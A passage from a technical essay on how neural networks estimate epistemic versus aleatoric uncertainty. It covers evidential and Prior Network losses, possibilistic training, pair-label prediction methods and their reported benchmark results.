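A Prior Network trained on CIFAR-10 distinguished images of house numbers from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 98.5%, compared with 90.8% for softmax entropy and 90.6% for Monte Carlo dropout. The comparison is a little uneven, because only the Prior Network's training included examples labelled as unfamiliar.

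This loss handles ambiguous inputs badly. Suppose half of the patients with a given scan need a cast. Half of the targets are then (99, 1) and half are (1, 99), and the single Beta distribution that best fits both is about Beta(0.21, 0.21), which is concentrated near 0 and 1. Its parameters total 0.42, less than the total of 2 that the network should give an unfamiliar input. The scan is therefore scored as even less familiar than an unfamiliar input, however many times it appeared in training.

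This probably explains one of Malinin and Gales's results. They used the Prior Network's mutual information to detect characters from other alphabets after adding heavy noise to handwritten digits, making many of them ambiguous. The AUROC fell to 22.3%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Differential entropy, which is highest for a flat distribution and low for one with two sharp peaks, still reached 99.8%.

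Their follow-up, *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019), swaps the two arguments of the divergence. The best output for the ambiguous scan is then Beta(50, 50), whose parameters are the averages of the two targets' parameters. It is centred on 50%, and its parameters sum to 100, as intended.

But the target total of 100 is hand-picked. A fracture that appears twice in the training set has the same target total as one that appears 2,000 times, so the network learns to separate familiar from unfamiliar images rather than to count how many similar examples it has seen. What it learns also depends on which unfamiliar examples it is trained on. *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* (2023) notes that nobody has samples of everything outside the task, so people substitute another dataset. Such training may not carry over to other unfamiliar images, as Hein and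 colleagues found with noise.

### Why the average loss favours false certainty

Evidential deep learning uses no unfamiliar examples, so the total has to come from the labels. Bengs and colleagues showed in 2022 why minimising the average loss does not provide it. The last two losses in the table above have the form $\mathbb{E}_{p\sim Q}[L(p,y)]$, where $L$ is the log-loss or squared error. Both are convex, so Jensen's inequality gives

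$$L(\bar p, y) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{p\sim Q}\big[L(p,y)\big].$$

Moving all of $Q$'s weight to its mean therefore never raises the loss, whatever label occurs. For example, if a coin has landed heads once and tails once, the average log-loss of reporting Beta($a$, $a$) is $\psi(2a)-\psi(a)$.

| Report | Tosses claimed | Average log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0 | 1.000 |
| Beta(2, 2) | 2 | 0.833 |
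| Beta(1001, 1001) | 2,000 | 0.693 |

The second row is the correct posterior under a uniform prior, but claiming 2,000 tosses gives a lower loss, and claiming 2 million would lower it slightly further. Squared error also falls, from 0.667 to 0.600 to 0.500. Bengs and colleagues proved that for any convex loss, the best report puts all its weight on one probability, regardless of the sample size.

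The first loss in Sensoy and colleagues' table depends only on the proportions of the parameters, so it favours neither high totals nor correct ones. For example, it is $\log 2$ for every Beta($a$, $a$). The loss leaves the total undetermined, just as an ordinary softmax classifier leaves the common level of the logits undetermined.

### What a regulariser does

The usual remedy is to penalise distance from a uniform belief. For $N$ tosses with labels $y_n$, the objective becomes

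$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N \mathbb{E}_{q\sim Q}\big[-\log P(y_n \mid q)\big] + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,\text{uniform}).$$

If a fraction $f$ of the tosses landed heads, the minimiser is proportional to the exponential of minus the average loss divided by $\lambda$:

$$Q(q) \;\propto\; q^{f/\lambda}(1-q)^{(1-f)/\lambda}.$$

This is a Beta distribution with parameters $1+f/\lambda$ and $1+(1-f)/\lambda$, so its total count is $2+1/\lambda$. The number of tosses again does not appear in the parameters. The next table gives the standard deviation of $Q$ when half the tosses are heads.

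| Tosses | Exact posterior | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.224 | 0.224 | 0.049 |
| 2,000 | 0.011 | 0.224 | 0.049 |

Only $\lambda = 1/N$ gives the Bayesian posterior. For a coin, we could set $\lambda$ to that value. But in a neural network, every training example has its own penalty term, and a sufficiently flexible network can minimise the objective separately for each kind of input. With $K$ classes, the total would then be $K+1/\lambda$ for every familiar input, whether common or rare.

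Setting $\lambda$ to one over the size of the dataset doesn't help. With 50,000 training scans, the network would output a count of 50,000 observations for every kind of scan, even one that appeared only twice. The right value would be one over the number of training scans that resemble the input, but that number is what we wanted the network to estimate.

In Bengs and colleagues' simulations, uncertainty did fall with more tosses at a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.1 or more. The entropy of $Q$ was 8.19 bits both for 100 tosses with $\lambda=1$ and for 1,000 tosses with $\lambda=10$, so it seems to have depended on $N/\lambda$. Adding up the losses and applying the penalty once to the whole dataset, instead of once per toss, produces this dependence. The simulations therefore show that $\lambda$ sets the scale of the uncertainty, but they don't illustrate the loss of information about the sample size.

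### Penalising only the wrong classes

Bengs and colleagues describe the evidential loss as essentially the regularised objective above, but the regulariser of Sensoy and colleagues penalises only evidence for the wrong classes. They reset the true class's parameter to 1 before computing the divergence from a uniform Dirichlet. The penalty's weight rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data.

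We can work out the effect for a coin, using the squared error loss and the penalty's full weight of 1. If half the tosses are heads, each side's evidence counts as wrong half the time. The loss is then lowest at about Beta(1.12, 1.12), which has a total of 2.24 and an uncertainty $u$ of 0.89, whether the network sees 20 tosses or 20 million. If every toss is heads, the penalty never applies to the evidence for heads, so the loss keeps falling as that evidence grows. The best $u$ is then zero, even after a single toss.

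So $u$ mostly reflects how consistent the labels are, which is closer to aleatoric uncertainty. An ambiguous X-ray would get a $u$ near 0.89 however well the network had learned that half of such patients need a cast. Sensoy and colleagues wanted the total evidence to shrink to zero for an example that the network cannot classify correctly. This aim makes sense for flagging likely errors, but it works against separating the two scans.

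### Whether another loss could work

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether any loss on labels could make it optimal for a learner to report its actual belief $Q$, just as cross-entropy makes it optimal to report the true probabilities. They call such a loss a proper second-order scoring rule, and call it strictly proper if every other report does worse.

The earlier argument about expected loss shows that no strictly proper rule exists. The loss for any given report depends only on the label, so its expected value depends on $Q$ only through the mean of $Q$. Someone who is sure that a scan is ambiguous and someone who thinks it is certainly one thing or the other expect the same loss from every possible report, so no loss can make each of them strictly prefer their own report.

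The theorem of Bengs and colleagues concerns weaker rules, for which an honest report only has to be at least as good as any other. It says that a loss cannot be proper in either of two cases:

1. The loss is almost continuous in the report, and one report has a lower loss than another on a label exactly when it gives that label a higher average probability.
2. For some label, one report has a lower loss than another despite giving that label a lower average probability. In addition, the first report's losses on the other labels exceed its loss on this one by no more, in total, than the second report's do.

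With two classes, the second case means that the first report has the lower loss whichever label occurs, so nobody would gain from making the second report, even if they believed it. According to the paper, losses that strongly favour a uniform belief behave this way. The first case seems too broad as stated. With two classes, the squared error of the average prediction satisfies its conditions and is proper in the weak sense. But it gives the same loss to every report with the same average, so it provides no reason to report the right spread.

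Bengs and colleagues note that their two cases are not exhaustive. They conclude that a learner needs a prior to learn about epistemic uncertainty, and that the prior influences how much uncertainty the learner reports.

### Comparing the output with retrained networks

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, test the reported spread against the spread of predictions from ordinary networks trained on fresh samples of the same size, which they call the reference distribution. This standard is much like the one that Jiménez and colleagues used to check ensembles.

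This standard is imperfect, and Jürgens and colleagues say that the reference is not a ground truth. If we estimate the probability of heads from two tosses of a fair coin, a quarter of the samples give an estimate of 0 and another quarter give 1. No sensible person who had seen two heads would adopt that distribution of estimates as their belief about the coin. But the reference distribution does narrow as the training set grows, and the epistemic uncertainty a network reports should at least do the same.

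Their theory extends the coin results to flexible networks and to tasks other than classification. If the network is trained on the log-loss of its average prediction, many different Dirichlet distributions fit equally well. If it is trained on the average loss, it does best by putting all its weight on one probability at each training input. If a penalty pulls the network's report towards a fixed distribution, there is always some $\lambda$ and some input for which the report differs from the reference. This last theorem is weaker than it sounds, since a different $\lambda$ might still work. The proof is more informative, because it shows that $\lambda$ fixes the total uncertainty over the training inputs, making the penalty an "uncertainty budget".

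In their experiment, the probability of label 1 was $0.5+0.4\sin(2\pi x)$. The training inputs lay between 0 and 0.5, while the test inputs went up to 1. They used training sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples and estimated the reference from 100 retrained networks.

- With the average loss and no penalty, the 95% intervals were extremely narrow. The Beta parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data.
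- A penalty with $\lambda=0.01$ widened the intervals, but they remained far from the reference, especially above 0.5, where there were no training data. By the formula above, the total count should be about 102 at each training input for all three sample sizes.
- With the log-loss of the average prediction, 40 networks trained on the same 1,000 examples reported widely different parameters. A penalty made them much more consistent.

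Changing $\lambda$ between 0.001 and 0.5 did not bring the reports much closer to the reference.

### Using the ranking and ignoring the size

Evidential methods nevertheless often do well at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Jürgens and colleagues point out that detection only requires ranking the inputs. A hospital could send the 5% of scans with the lowest totals to a radiologist without trusting the totals' exact values. But it couldn't use the totals to decide whether a consultation is worth its fee, because that depends on the size of the expected regret.

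*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis, 2026) models clicks on search results using the probability that a user looks at a position and the probability that the result there is attractive. It learns a Beta distribution for each. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis show that the best fit also puts all of each distribution's weight on a single value. They still use the method, citing Meinert and colleagues' argument that evidential outputs are a useful heuristic and not an exact measurement.

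The defence is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the ranking should be right. The loss doesn't constrain the network's outputs on inputs unlike the training data, so the ranking there has to come from the network's features, perhaps through the same filtering that Pearce and colleagues use to explain why softmax confidence falls. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that evidential scores may act as estimates of density in feature space, but say this needs more research. Until then, the ranking needs to be tested on each model. It could easily fail when many familiar inputs are ambiguous, because Sensoy and colleagues' regulariser also gives those inputs low totals.

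### Counts from densities and from ensembles

Posterior Networks, which Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann introduced in 2020, build the dependence on familiarity into the architecture. The network maps an input to a feature vector $h$, learns a density $q_k(h)$ for each class, and sets

$$\alpha_k = 1 + N_k\, q_k(h),$$

where $N_k$ is the number of training examples in class $k$. No unfamiliar examples are necessary, because a density has to integrate to one and so cannot be high everywhere. Multiplying by $N_k$ also addresses an earlier objection to density scores, that they measure the share of training examples near an input and not their number.

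A density depends on the units of the feature space, so the result is still not a true count. In six dimensions, doubling every coordinate divides all densities by 64 without changing how well the features separate the classes. The scale therefore has to be set during training. Posterior Networks train with the average log-loss and an entropy penalty, the regularised objective whose total depends on $\lambda$. Feature collapse can also make the method fail, as it can other density scores.

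Training an ensemble first can also supply the missing information. *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021), a survey of these methods, includes ensemble distribution distillation, in which a single network learns to predict the spread of an ensemble's outputs. Each member's probability vector serves as a draw from $Q$, so ordinary statistical methods can fit a distribution to them. For the earlier ensemble that predicted 0.95, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, the parameters of the best-fitting Beta distribution total about 1.2. For five predictions of 0.5, the fit keeps improving as the total grows, without limit. The single network takes little compute to run, but it inherits any error that all the members share.

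### Possibilistic training

Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026), in *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, replace probability at the second level with possibility theory. A possibility function gives each candidate a plausibility between 0 and 1, and its highest value has to be 1, whereas a probability density has to integrate to 1. Complete ignorance is a plausibility of 1 for everything. For a coin with $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the plausibility of a bias $q$ is its likelihood divided by the highest likelihood:

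$$\frac{q^h(1-q)^t}{\max_r\, r^h(1-r)^t}.$$

This is the ratio we used to compare the two coins earlier. It depends on sample size, so a bias of 0.6 has a plausibility of 0.96 after 2 evenly split tosses and $2\times10^{-18}$ after 2,000. It also doesn't require a prior over the candidates.

The plausibility of a neural network's prediction at input $x$ is the plausibility of the best-fitting weights that produce it. A prediction of 90%, for example, is implausible if every network that makes it fits the training data much worse than the best network does. This is a good measure of how well the data support a prediction, but nobody can compute it exactly for a large network.

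Ni and colleagues make the original definition tractable by assuming that a modern network can make any prediction at one training input without fitting the others worse. The plausibility of a prediction then depends only on that input's label. If the label is "cast", a 90% prediction has a plausibility of 0.9, whether the training set contains one similar scan or thousands. The approximation removes the information about sample size that made the original definition attractive.

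The method, called DAPPr, then trains a network to output Dirichlet parameters that match this approximation. The training loss again keeps falling as evidence grows without limit. With two classes and the wrong class's parameter at its minimum of 1, the divergence that DAPPr minimises falls from 0.52 when the true class's parameter is 2 to 0.10 at 10 and 0.01 at 100. DAPPr's regulariser penalises only the wrong classes' parameters, so it does not stop the true class's parameter from growing.

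Its rankings are good, though. The next table shows some of Ni and colleagues' results for networks trained on CIFAR-10, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve. Guessing would score about 28% with house numbers and 50% with CIFAR-100. The table includes two refinements of evidential learning by Yoon and Kim: DAEDL (2024), which takes feature density into account, and F-EDL (2025), which uses a more flexible family of distributions than the Dirichlet.

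| Method | Accuracy | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Network, original loss | 23.9 | 49.6 | 58.2 |
| Prior Network, reversed divergence | 85.5 | 65.4 | 69.4 |
| Posterior Network | 88.5 | 82.3 | 82.3 |
| Evidential deep learning | 83.6 | 79.1 | 84.2 |
| DAEDL | 91.1 | 85.5 | 88.2 |
| F-EDL | 91.2 | 91.2 | 88.4 |
| DAPPr | 92.0 | 91.7 | 89.4 |
| Ensemble of softmax networks | 93.8 | 86.9 | 89.9 |

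With a single network, DAPPr beat the ensemble on house numbers and nearly matched it on CIFAR-100. An ensemble of DAPPr networks did better, at 94.7% on house numbers and 91.5% on CIFAR-100. When the networks were trained on CIFAR-100, F-EDL was slightly better than DAPPr at detecting both sets of unfamiliar images.

Ni and colleagues also varied the number of CIFAR-100 training images. DAPPr's reported uncertainty fell steadily as the training set grew, while that of the original evidential method sometimes rose. The fall is encouraging, but the approximate objective does not explain it, so it probably comes from how the network generalises between similar images. Possibility theory alone does not explain the detection results either. On a dataset of bird species, removing the penalty on the wrong classes lowered the average detection score from 72.2% to 53.7%, and replacing it with the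 regulariser from evidential deep learning gave 61.5%.

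## Using repeated labels for the same input

The methods in the last two sections learn from one label per input, so their estimates of epistemic uncertainty rest on assumptions that we can't test with those labels. With a second label for the same input, the estimates depend much less on such assumptions. For example, two radiologists might separately read the same scan and decide whether the patient needs a cast. The true probability $p^*(x)$ is then the chance that a randomly chosen radiologist would recommend a cast for that scan.

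### What the second label reveals

Two labels per scan distinguish the group of ambiguous scans from the group that mixes clear scans of both kinds. An ambiguous scan's labels, "cast" or "no cast", behave like two tosses of a fair coin, so they disagree half the time, whereas a clear scan's two labels always agree. Ten scans are almost always enough to reveal the difference, since the chance that ten ambiguous scans all get matching labels is only 1 in 1,024. Ahdritz and colleagues use this contrast to motivate their method.

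Pairs also measure everything in between. Both radiologists recommend a cast for a given scan with probability $p^{*2}$, so if $m$ is the average of $p^*$ over the group,

$$P(11) - m^2 = \mathbb{E}[p^{*2}] - m^2 = \mathrm{Var}(p^*).$$

This is the epistemic part of the total variance, which single labels could not determine. The aleatoric part is half the rate at which the two labels disagree, since $P(01)+P(10) = 2\,\mathbb{E}[p^*(1-p^*)]$. The next table applies this to the three groups from the earlier discussion of single labels.

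| Group | 11 | 01 or 10 | 00 | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous scans | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Clear scans, mixed | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Cancer patients (risk of 100% or 20%) | 52% | 16% | 32% | 0.08 | 0.16 |

### Training a network to predict pairs

Johnson and colleagues turn this observation into a training method.

1. Collect two independent labels for each training input.
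2. Give the network $K \times K$ outputs instead of $K$, with one softmax over all the possible pairs. The order of the labels carries no information, so make the table of outputs symmetric.
3. Train with cross-entropy on the pair, $-\log \hat p(y_1,y_2\mid x)$.
4. For a new input, add up a row of the table to get the ordinary prediction $\hat p(y\mid x)$. Divide $\hat p(y,y\mid x)$ by it to get $\hat p(y\mid y,x)$, the probability that the second label is $y$ if the first one was.

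The new input needs no labels. Johnson and colleagues compare the network to a student who may copy from a neighbour, which helps only if the student doesn't already know the answer. They measure how much the first label would change the prediction of the second:

$$\hat V(y\mid x) = \hat p(y\mid x)\,\big[\hat p(y\mid y,x) - \hat p(y\mid x)\big].$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives $\hat p(y,y\mid x) - \hat p(y\mid x)^2$, which is the expression for $\mathrm{Var}(p^*)$ above with predicted probabilities in place of observed frequencies. For an ambiguous scan, the two radiologists' opinions are independent, so the variance is $0.5\,(0.5-0.5)=0$. For a scan from the mixed group, the second radiologist always agrees with the first, so the variance is $0.5\,(1-0.5)=0.25$.

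The formula gives the right variance if the network is calibrated on pairs. Johnson and colleagues call a predictor *second-order calibrated* if, for some grouping of the inputs, its prediction and its reported covariance matrix equal the average and the covariance of $p^*$ in each group. They prove that a calibrated prediction of pairs determines a second-order calibrated prediction, and vice versa. A calibrated pair prediction is the group average of $p^*(y_1)\,p^*(y_2)$. Summing it over $y_2$ gives the average of $p^*(y_1)$, and subtracting the product of the averages of $p^*(y_1)$ and $p^*(y_2)$ from it gives the covariance. Adding that product back to the covariance recovers the pair prediction.

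The expected loss on two labels for the same input depends on the covariance of a second-order distribution as well as its mean. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule for such pairs, so ordinary training on them targets the right variance, which no loss on a single label can do.

### Error bars for the true probabilities

If the pair predictions are calibrated, the average squared difference between $\hat p$ and $p^*$ equals the average reported variance. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a fraction $\beta$ of inputs can then have an error larger than $\sqrt{\hat V/\beta}$. Suppose such a network outputs 50% for a group of scans and reports a variance of 0.001. For at least 95% of those scans, the true probability is within $\sqrt{0.001/0.05}$, or about 14 percentage points, of 50%.

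Real networks are not perfectly calibrated, so for two-class problems Johnson and colleagues add a correction based on held-out pairs. It relies on the identity

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_1-\hat p)(y_2-\hat p)\mid x\big] = (p^*-\hat p)^2 .$$

With a single label, the average of $(y-\hat p)^2$ is $(p^*-\hat p)^2 + p^*(1-p^*)$, which mixes the network's error with the noise in the label. With two independent labels for the same input, the product $(y_1-\hat p)(y_2-\hat p)$ averages to $(p^*-\hat p)^2$, so the squared error can be estimated without observing $p^*$. The correction divides each product by the reported variance, finds an upper confidence limit for the average ratio, and multiplies all the variances by that limit.

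The resulting intervals are valid for any data distribution and any network, though they are wide if the network is bad. Barber's theorem, which rules out short intervals of this kind, does not apply because it assumes that no input repeats. The method also requires choosing a minimum variance, to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero. In a one-dimensional example, too small a minimum made the intervals needlessly wide, and too large a minimum made them the same width for every input.

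### A test on images with many annotators

CIFAR-10H contains the 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-10, each labelled by more than 50 people. The share of people who chose each class approximates $p^*$ well, so one can compare a network's reported variance with its actual squared error. Johnson and colleagues first trained networks on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs, which had three labels each, then on half of CIFAR-10H, and tested them on the other half. The pair networks received two randomly chosen labels at each step. The competing methods received the same two labels as separate examples, so they had no less data.

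A harder variant splits each class into three subclasses that occur at fixed random rates, which adds aleatoric uncertainty. It also rearranges the pixels in the middle of every image in the same way. A network could in principle undo this, so any uncertainty the rearrangement adds is epistemic.

The values in the table are summed over the classes and averaged over eight training runs. SNGP is an architecture that limits how much each layer distorts distances and ends in an approximate Gaussian process. An epinet is a small added network whose random input makes the predictions vary.

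| Method | Reported variance | Squared error | Reported, harder variant | Squared error, harder variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Pair prediction, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
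| Pair prediction, SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The best pair model and the ensemble were both 94.9% accurate and had almost the same squared error. But the pair model's reported variance matched its error, while the ensemble's was about a quarter of its error on the original images and less than a tenth on the harder ones. In a single run with the rearranged pixels but the original classes, the ensemble's error rose to 0.289 and its reported variance only to 0.028. The pair model's error was 0.286 and its reported variance was 0.280.

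The evidential network's large error came instead from its regulariser. When annotators disagreed about a few classes, the regulariser pushed the predictions towards equal probabilities for all ten, including classes nobody had chosen. The network's reported variance could not reflect this error, because a Dirichlet distribution whose ten parameters are all at least 1 can't have a variance above about 0.023 for any class.

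Overestimates and underestimates of variance could cancel in the averages, so Johnson and colleagues also sorted the predictions into 100 bins by reported variance and compared variance with squared error in each bin. The average gap, again summed over classes, was 0.009 for the best pair model and 0.039 for the ensemble. Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, likewise found that methods with similar predictive performance differed substantially in how well their reported epistemic uncertainty matched their errors.

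The pair-prediction networks sometimes overfitted the small dataset and produced negative variances, which are impossible, so the researchers added a penalty to discourage them. The ordinary pair network also understated its error by about a quarter on the original images.

### Statements about the digits of π

A language model can give a sentence a low probability because the sentence is probably false or because there are many other ways to say the same thing. To separate these causes, Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π", each followed by two randomly chosen true statements about that digit. Early digits came up more often than later ones, so the model learned the early ones and had to guess the rest.

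The score is the ratio $\hat p(y\mid x)/\hat p(y\mid y,x)$. Suppose that a statement has probability $c$ when it is true and zero when it is false, and that it is true for a fraction $f$ of the digits that the model can't tell apart. Its probability as the first response is $fc$. If it occurred as the first response, it must be true, so its probability as the second is $c$. The ratio is $fc/c = f$, the chance that the statement is true, and it doesn't depend on the number of alternative phrasings.

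| Digit | Statement | Probability as first response | Probability after the same response | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 236th, learned | "That is 8" | 1.9% | 1.9% | 0.99 |
| 2,506th, not learned | "That's an even number" | 2.5% | 4.8% | 0.53 |
| 2,506th, not learned | "That is spelled with 5 letters" | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.28 |
| 2,506th, not learned | "That's spelled S E V E N" | 0.2% | 2.4% | 0.09 |

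Half of the ten digits are even, three have five-letter names and one is seven, so the last three ratios are close to the probabilities that someone who knew nothing about the digit should assign. The ordinary probability is misleading here because it is higher for the guess "That's an even number" than for the true statement "That is 8".

Johnson and colleagues sampled 120 statements for each of the first 3,000 digits. The share of false statements was generally slightly below one minus the ratio, as their theory predicts. Discarding statements by this score left a similar or smaller share of false ones than discarding them by probability or by how often equivalent answers recurred. The score failed on some malformed or false first responses, where the model's second prediction was better than its first. In those cases the ratio rose far above 1, sometimes past 10,000, which is impossible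 for a calibrated model. Johnson and colleagues therefore kept only statements with ratios close to 1.

### More than two labels

Two labels per scan determine the mean and variance of $p^*$ within a group, but not the shape of its distribution. Suppose that in one group the true probability is 20% for half of the scans and 80% for the rest. In another group it is 0% for 18% of the scans, 100% for another 18%, and 50% for the remaining 64%. Both groups have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.09, so pairs of labels have the same distribution in both. So do triples, because both distributions of $p^*$ are symmetric around 50%. With four labels per scan, all four agree 41% of the time in the first group and 44% in the second.

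This matters for some measures of uncertainty but not others. The average Shannon entropy is 0.72 bits in the first group and 0.64 bits in the second, so pairs of labels can't determine it. The Brier entropy, $4p(1-p)$, averages 0.64 in both groups. Two labels per input are enough to determine this average because the formula contains no power of $p$ above the second.

Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea to $k$ labels per input. They call a predictor *higher-order calibrated* if the second-order distribution it outputs equals the actual distribution of $p^*$ over all inputs that get the same output. The predictor's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty then equals the average true aleatoric uncertainty over those inputs, and its mutual information equals the average divergence of their true probabilities from the mean. Both equalities hold without assumptions about the data.

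Nobody can check this property directly, because $p^*$ is unobservable. What one can check is *$k$th-order calibration*, which requires the predictor to output the right distribution of label counts among $k$ labels. A predictor with a $k$th-order error of $\epsilon$ has a higher-order error of at most

$$\epsilon + \frac{K}{2\sqrt{k}},$$

where the error is the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and true distributions of probability vectors. For two classes, the extra term is $1/\sqrt{k}$, so it takes 100 labels per input to bring it down to 0.1. For ten classes it takes 2,500. This is a worst-case bound, and for a particular measure such as the Brier entropy far fewer labels suffice.

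Ahdritz and colleagues also give a simple way to reach $k$th-order calibration with an existing classifier. The method groups inputs by the classifier's prediction, collects $k$ labels for each of a sample of inputs from each group, and outputs the label proportions in that sample as the second-order distribution. The number of inputs needed grows with the number of possible label counts. The next table shows how many inputs per group their theorem requires for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability.

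| Labels per input | Two classes | Ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 8,200 |
| 5 | 1,400 | 280,000 |
| 10 | 2,100 | 12.8 million |

In practice the method can work with much less. Ahdritz and colleagues trained a classifier on ordinary CIFAR-10 labels, sorted half of CIFAR-10H into 100 groups by the most likely class and its probability, and tested on the other half. The error in the aleatoric estimate fell as they used more labels per image, and using more than two clearly helped. The images with the largest epistemic share mostly showed objects at odd angles or in tight crops, which people recognised easily, while those with the largest aleatoric share were mostly blurred or otherwise ambiguous.

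Coarse groups overstate how much the classifier has failed to learn. Two photographs in the same group get the same estimate even if the classifier's full output distinguishes them, and the difference between them counts as epistemic uncertainty.

### Correcting a variance after training

A method by Ciosek and colleagues uses pairs of labels for the same input to correct the output of any two-class model that reports a mean and a variance, including an ensemble. It adds a little random noise to both numbers, which smooths the relationships it estimates. It then fits two curves that take the noisy mean and variance as inputs. One predicts the first label and so estimates the average of $p^*$, and the other predicts the product of the two labels and so estimates the average of $p^{*2}$. Together, these estimates give a corrected mean and variance.

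In a simulation, the variance estimates from an ensemble of 20 networks trained on only 24 examples had a correlation of 0.10 with the true variance. After a correction based on 20,000 pairs, the correlation was 0.74. The networks' disagreement evidently contained some information about where the ensemble was wrong, but both its scale and its form needed correcting.

The scale of the uncertainty scores matters when acting on them costs money. In a second simulation, a clinic could refer borderline patients to a panel of specialists for a fee. The uncorrected scores ranked the patients correctly but were too low for those who would benefit from referral, so a threshold near the fee excluded all of them. Referrals based on the corrected scores were almost as good as referrals based on the true values.

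The third test used real labels for 300 items about the weather, each with votes from 20 people. The task was to find items on which two new voters would disagree. They disagreed on 46.4% of the items the method selected, compared with 30.9% for a correction that used single labels and 49.8% for an ideal selection. The result is less realistic than the real labels suggest, because the researchers constructed the model's scores so that neither the mean nor the variance was informative on its own.

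### Learning from disagreement directly

With several labels per input, one could also train a network to predict how much the annotators disagree, without using pairs. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues, 2026) does this with two separate output branches. One learns the entropy of the annotators' labels as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, and the other learns the size of the model's error as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The correlation between the two estimates was about zero for this method and above 0.7 for the competing methods.

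Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't show that either estimate is right. Both training targets have problems. The entropy of a few labels is too low on average. For a fair coin, five tosses give an average entropy of 0.58 nats, compared with the true 0.69. The error target is the difference between the predicted probability and a label of 0 or 1, so a prediction of 50% has an error of 0.5 whichever label occurs. An ambiguous X-ray and a clear one that the network can't classify would therefore get the same epistemic target. Johnson and colleagues avoid this problem by multiplying two errors, which cancels the noise.

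### When the labels are not independent

All the results about pairs require the two labels to be independent given the input, and using one label twice is the most extreme violation. *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia et al., 2025) extends pair prediction to numerical outputs and proves that, when a model is trained this way, its epistemic estimate equals the total uncertainty. In a classifier, $\hat p(y\mid y,x)$ becomes 1 and the variance formula gives $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, even for a perfectly ambiguous scan.

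Partial copying causes a proportional error. If the second radiologist repeats the first one's answer for a fraction $\rho$ of the scans, the estimate becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(p^*) + \rho\,\mathbb{E}\big[p^*(1-p^*)\big].$$

With $\rho = 0.2$, a group of ambiguous scans gets an epistemic variance of 0.05 instead of 0, a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. The estimate can also be too low. Suppose the same two radiologists read every scan, and one always recommends a cast for an ambiguous scan while the other never does. Their labels always disagree, so the formula gives $-0.25$. Choosing the annotators at random for each input avoids this.

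Annotators may also share information that the network lacks, such as the patient's history. Their labels are then correlated given the image alone, and the method counts this shared information as epistemic uncertainty. Johnson and colleagues consider this useful because it flags cases where experts have relevant knowledge that the model lacks. They demonstrated it with simulated routes around or across a frozen lake with one unsafe patch. The experts always knew where the patch was, and both routes in a training pair avoided the same patch, but the model was shown its location only half the time. When the location was hidden, their method rejected routes across the lake and kept those around it.

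### Outcomes that happen once

Many outcomes can't be repeated, such as health outcomes, which Ahdritz and colleagues note occur once per patient. A hospital can ask two radiologists whether a patient needs a cast, but it can't observe twice whether the bone heals without one. Pairs of opinions measure uncertainty about what radiologists would say. If radiologists all misread a certain kind of fracture, their labels agree and the estimated uncertainty is low.

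Repeated labels are easier to obtain in other settings. Foglia and colleagues point to laboratory experiments, which researchers often repeat anyway. When training a small model to imitate a large one, researchers can sample as many answers from the large model as they need. With human annotators, a second label for the same input costs about as much as a first label for a new one, and Ahdritz and colleagues leave open how best to divide a budget between repeated labels and new inputs.

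### Groups and unfamiliar inputs

Even with perfect pairs, the guarantees hold only on average over inputs that the network does not distinguish. Suppose 80% of the scans that get a prediction of 50% are ambiguous and the other 20% are an even mix of clear cases. A second-order calibrated network outputs a variance of 0.05 for all of them. This is the correct average of 0 for the ambiguous scans and 0.25 for the clear ones, but it is wrong for every individual scan.

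The guarantees also assume that new inputs come from the same source as the pairs. Pairs of labels for scans from one machine guarantee nothing about scans from another. The pair network's output is itself a softmax, so it can be as confident on unfamiliar inputs as an ordinary classifier. Since $\hat p(y\mid y,x)$ can't exceed 1, the reported variance can't exceed $\hat p(1-\hat p)$. If the network assigns a cast a probability of 99.9% on a scan unlike any in its training data, it can report a variance of at most 0.001, even if the prediction is wrong.

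## Testing whether reported epistemic uncertainty is correct

With two independent labels per scan, a hospital can compare a classifier's reported variance with its squared error (see the previous section). Most datasets have only one label per input, so researchers usually rely on other tests. It makes sense to start with the ones that are easiest to run, because a method that fails them is hardly worth testing further.

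### Retraining with less data and noisier labels

Kendall and Gal ran the most basic check in 2017 by training networks on different fractions of a dataset. With more training data, the average epistemic uncertainty on test images fell, while the aleatoric uncertainty stayed roughly constant.

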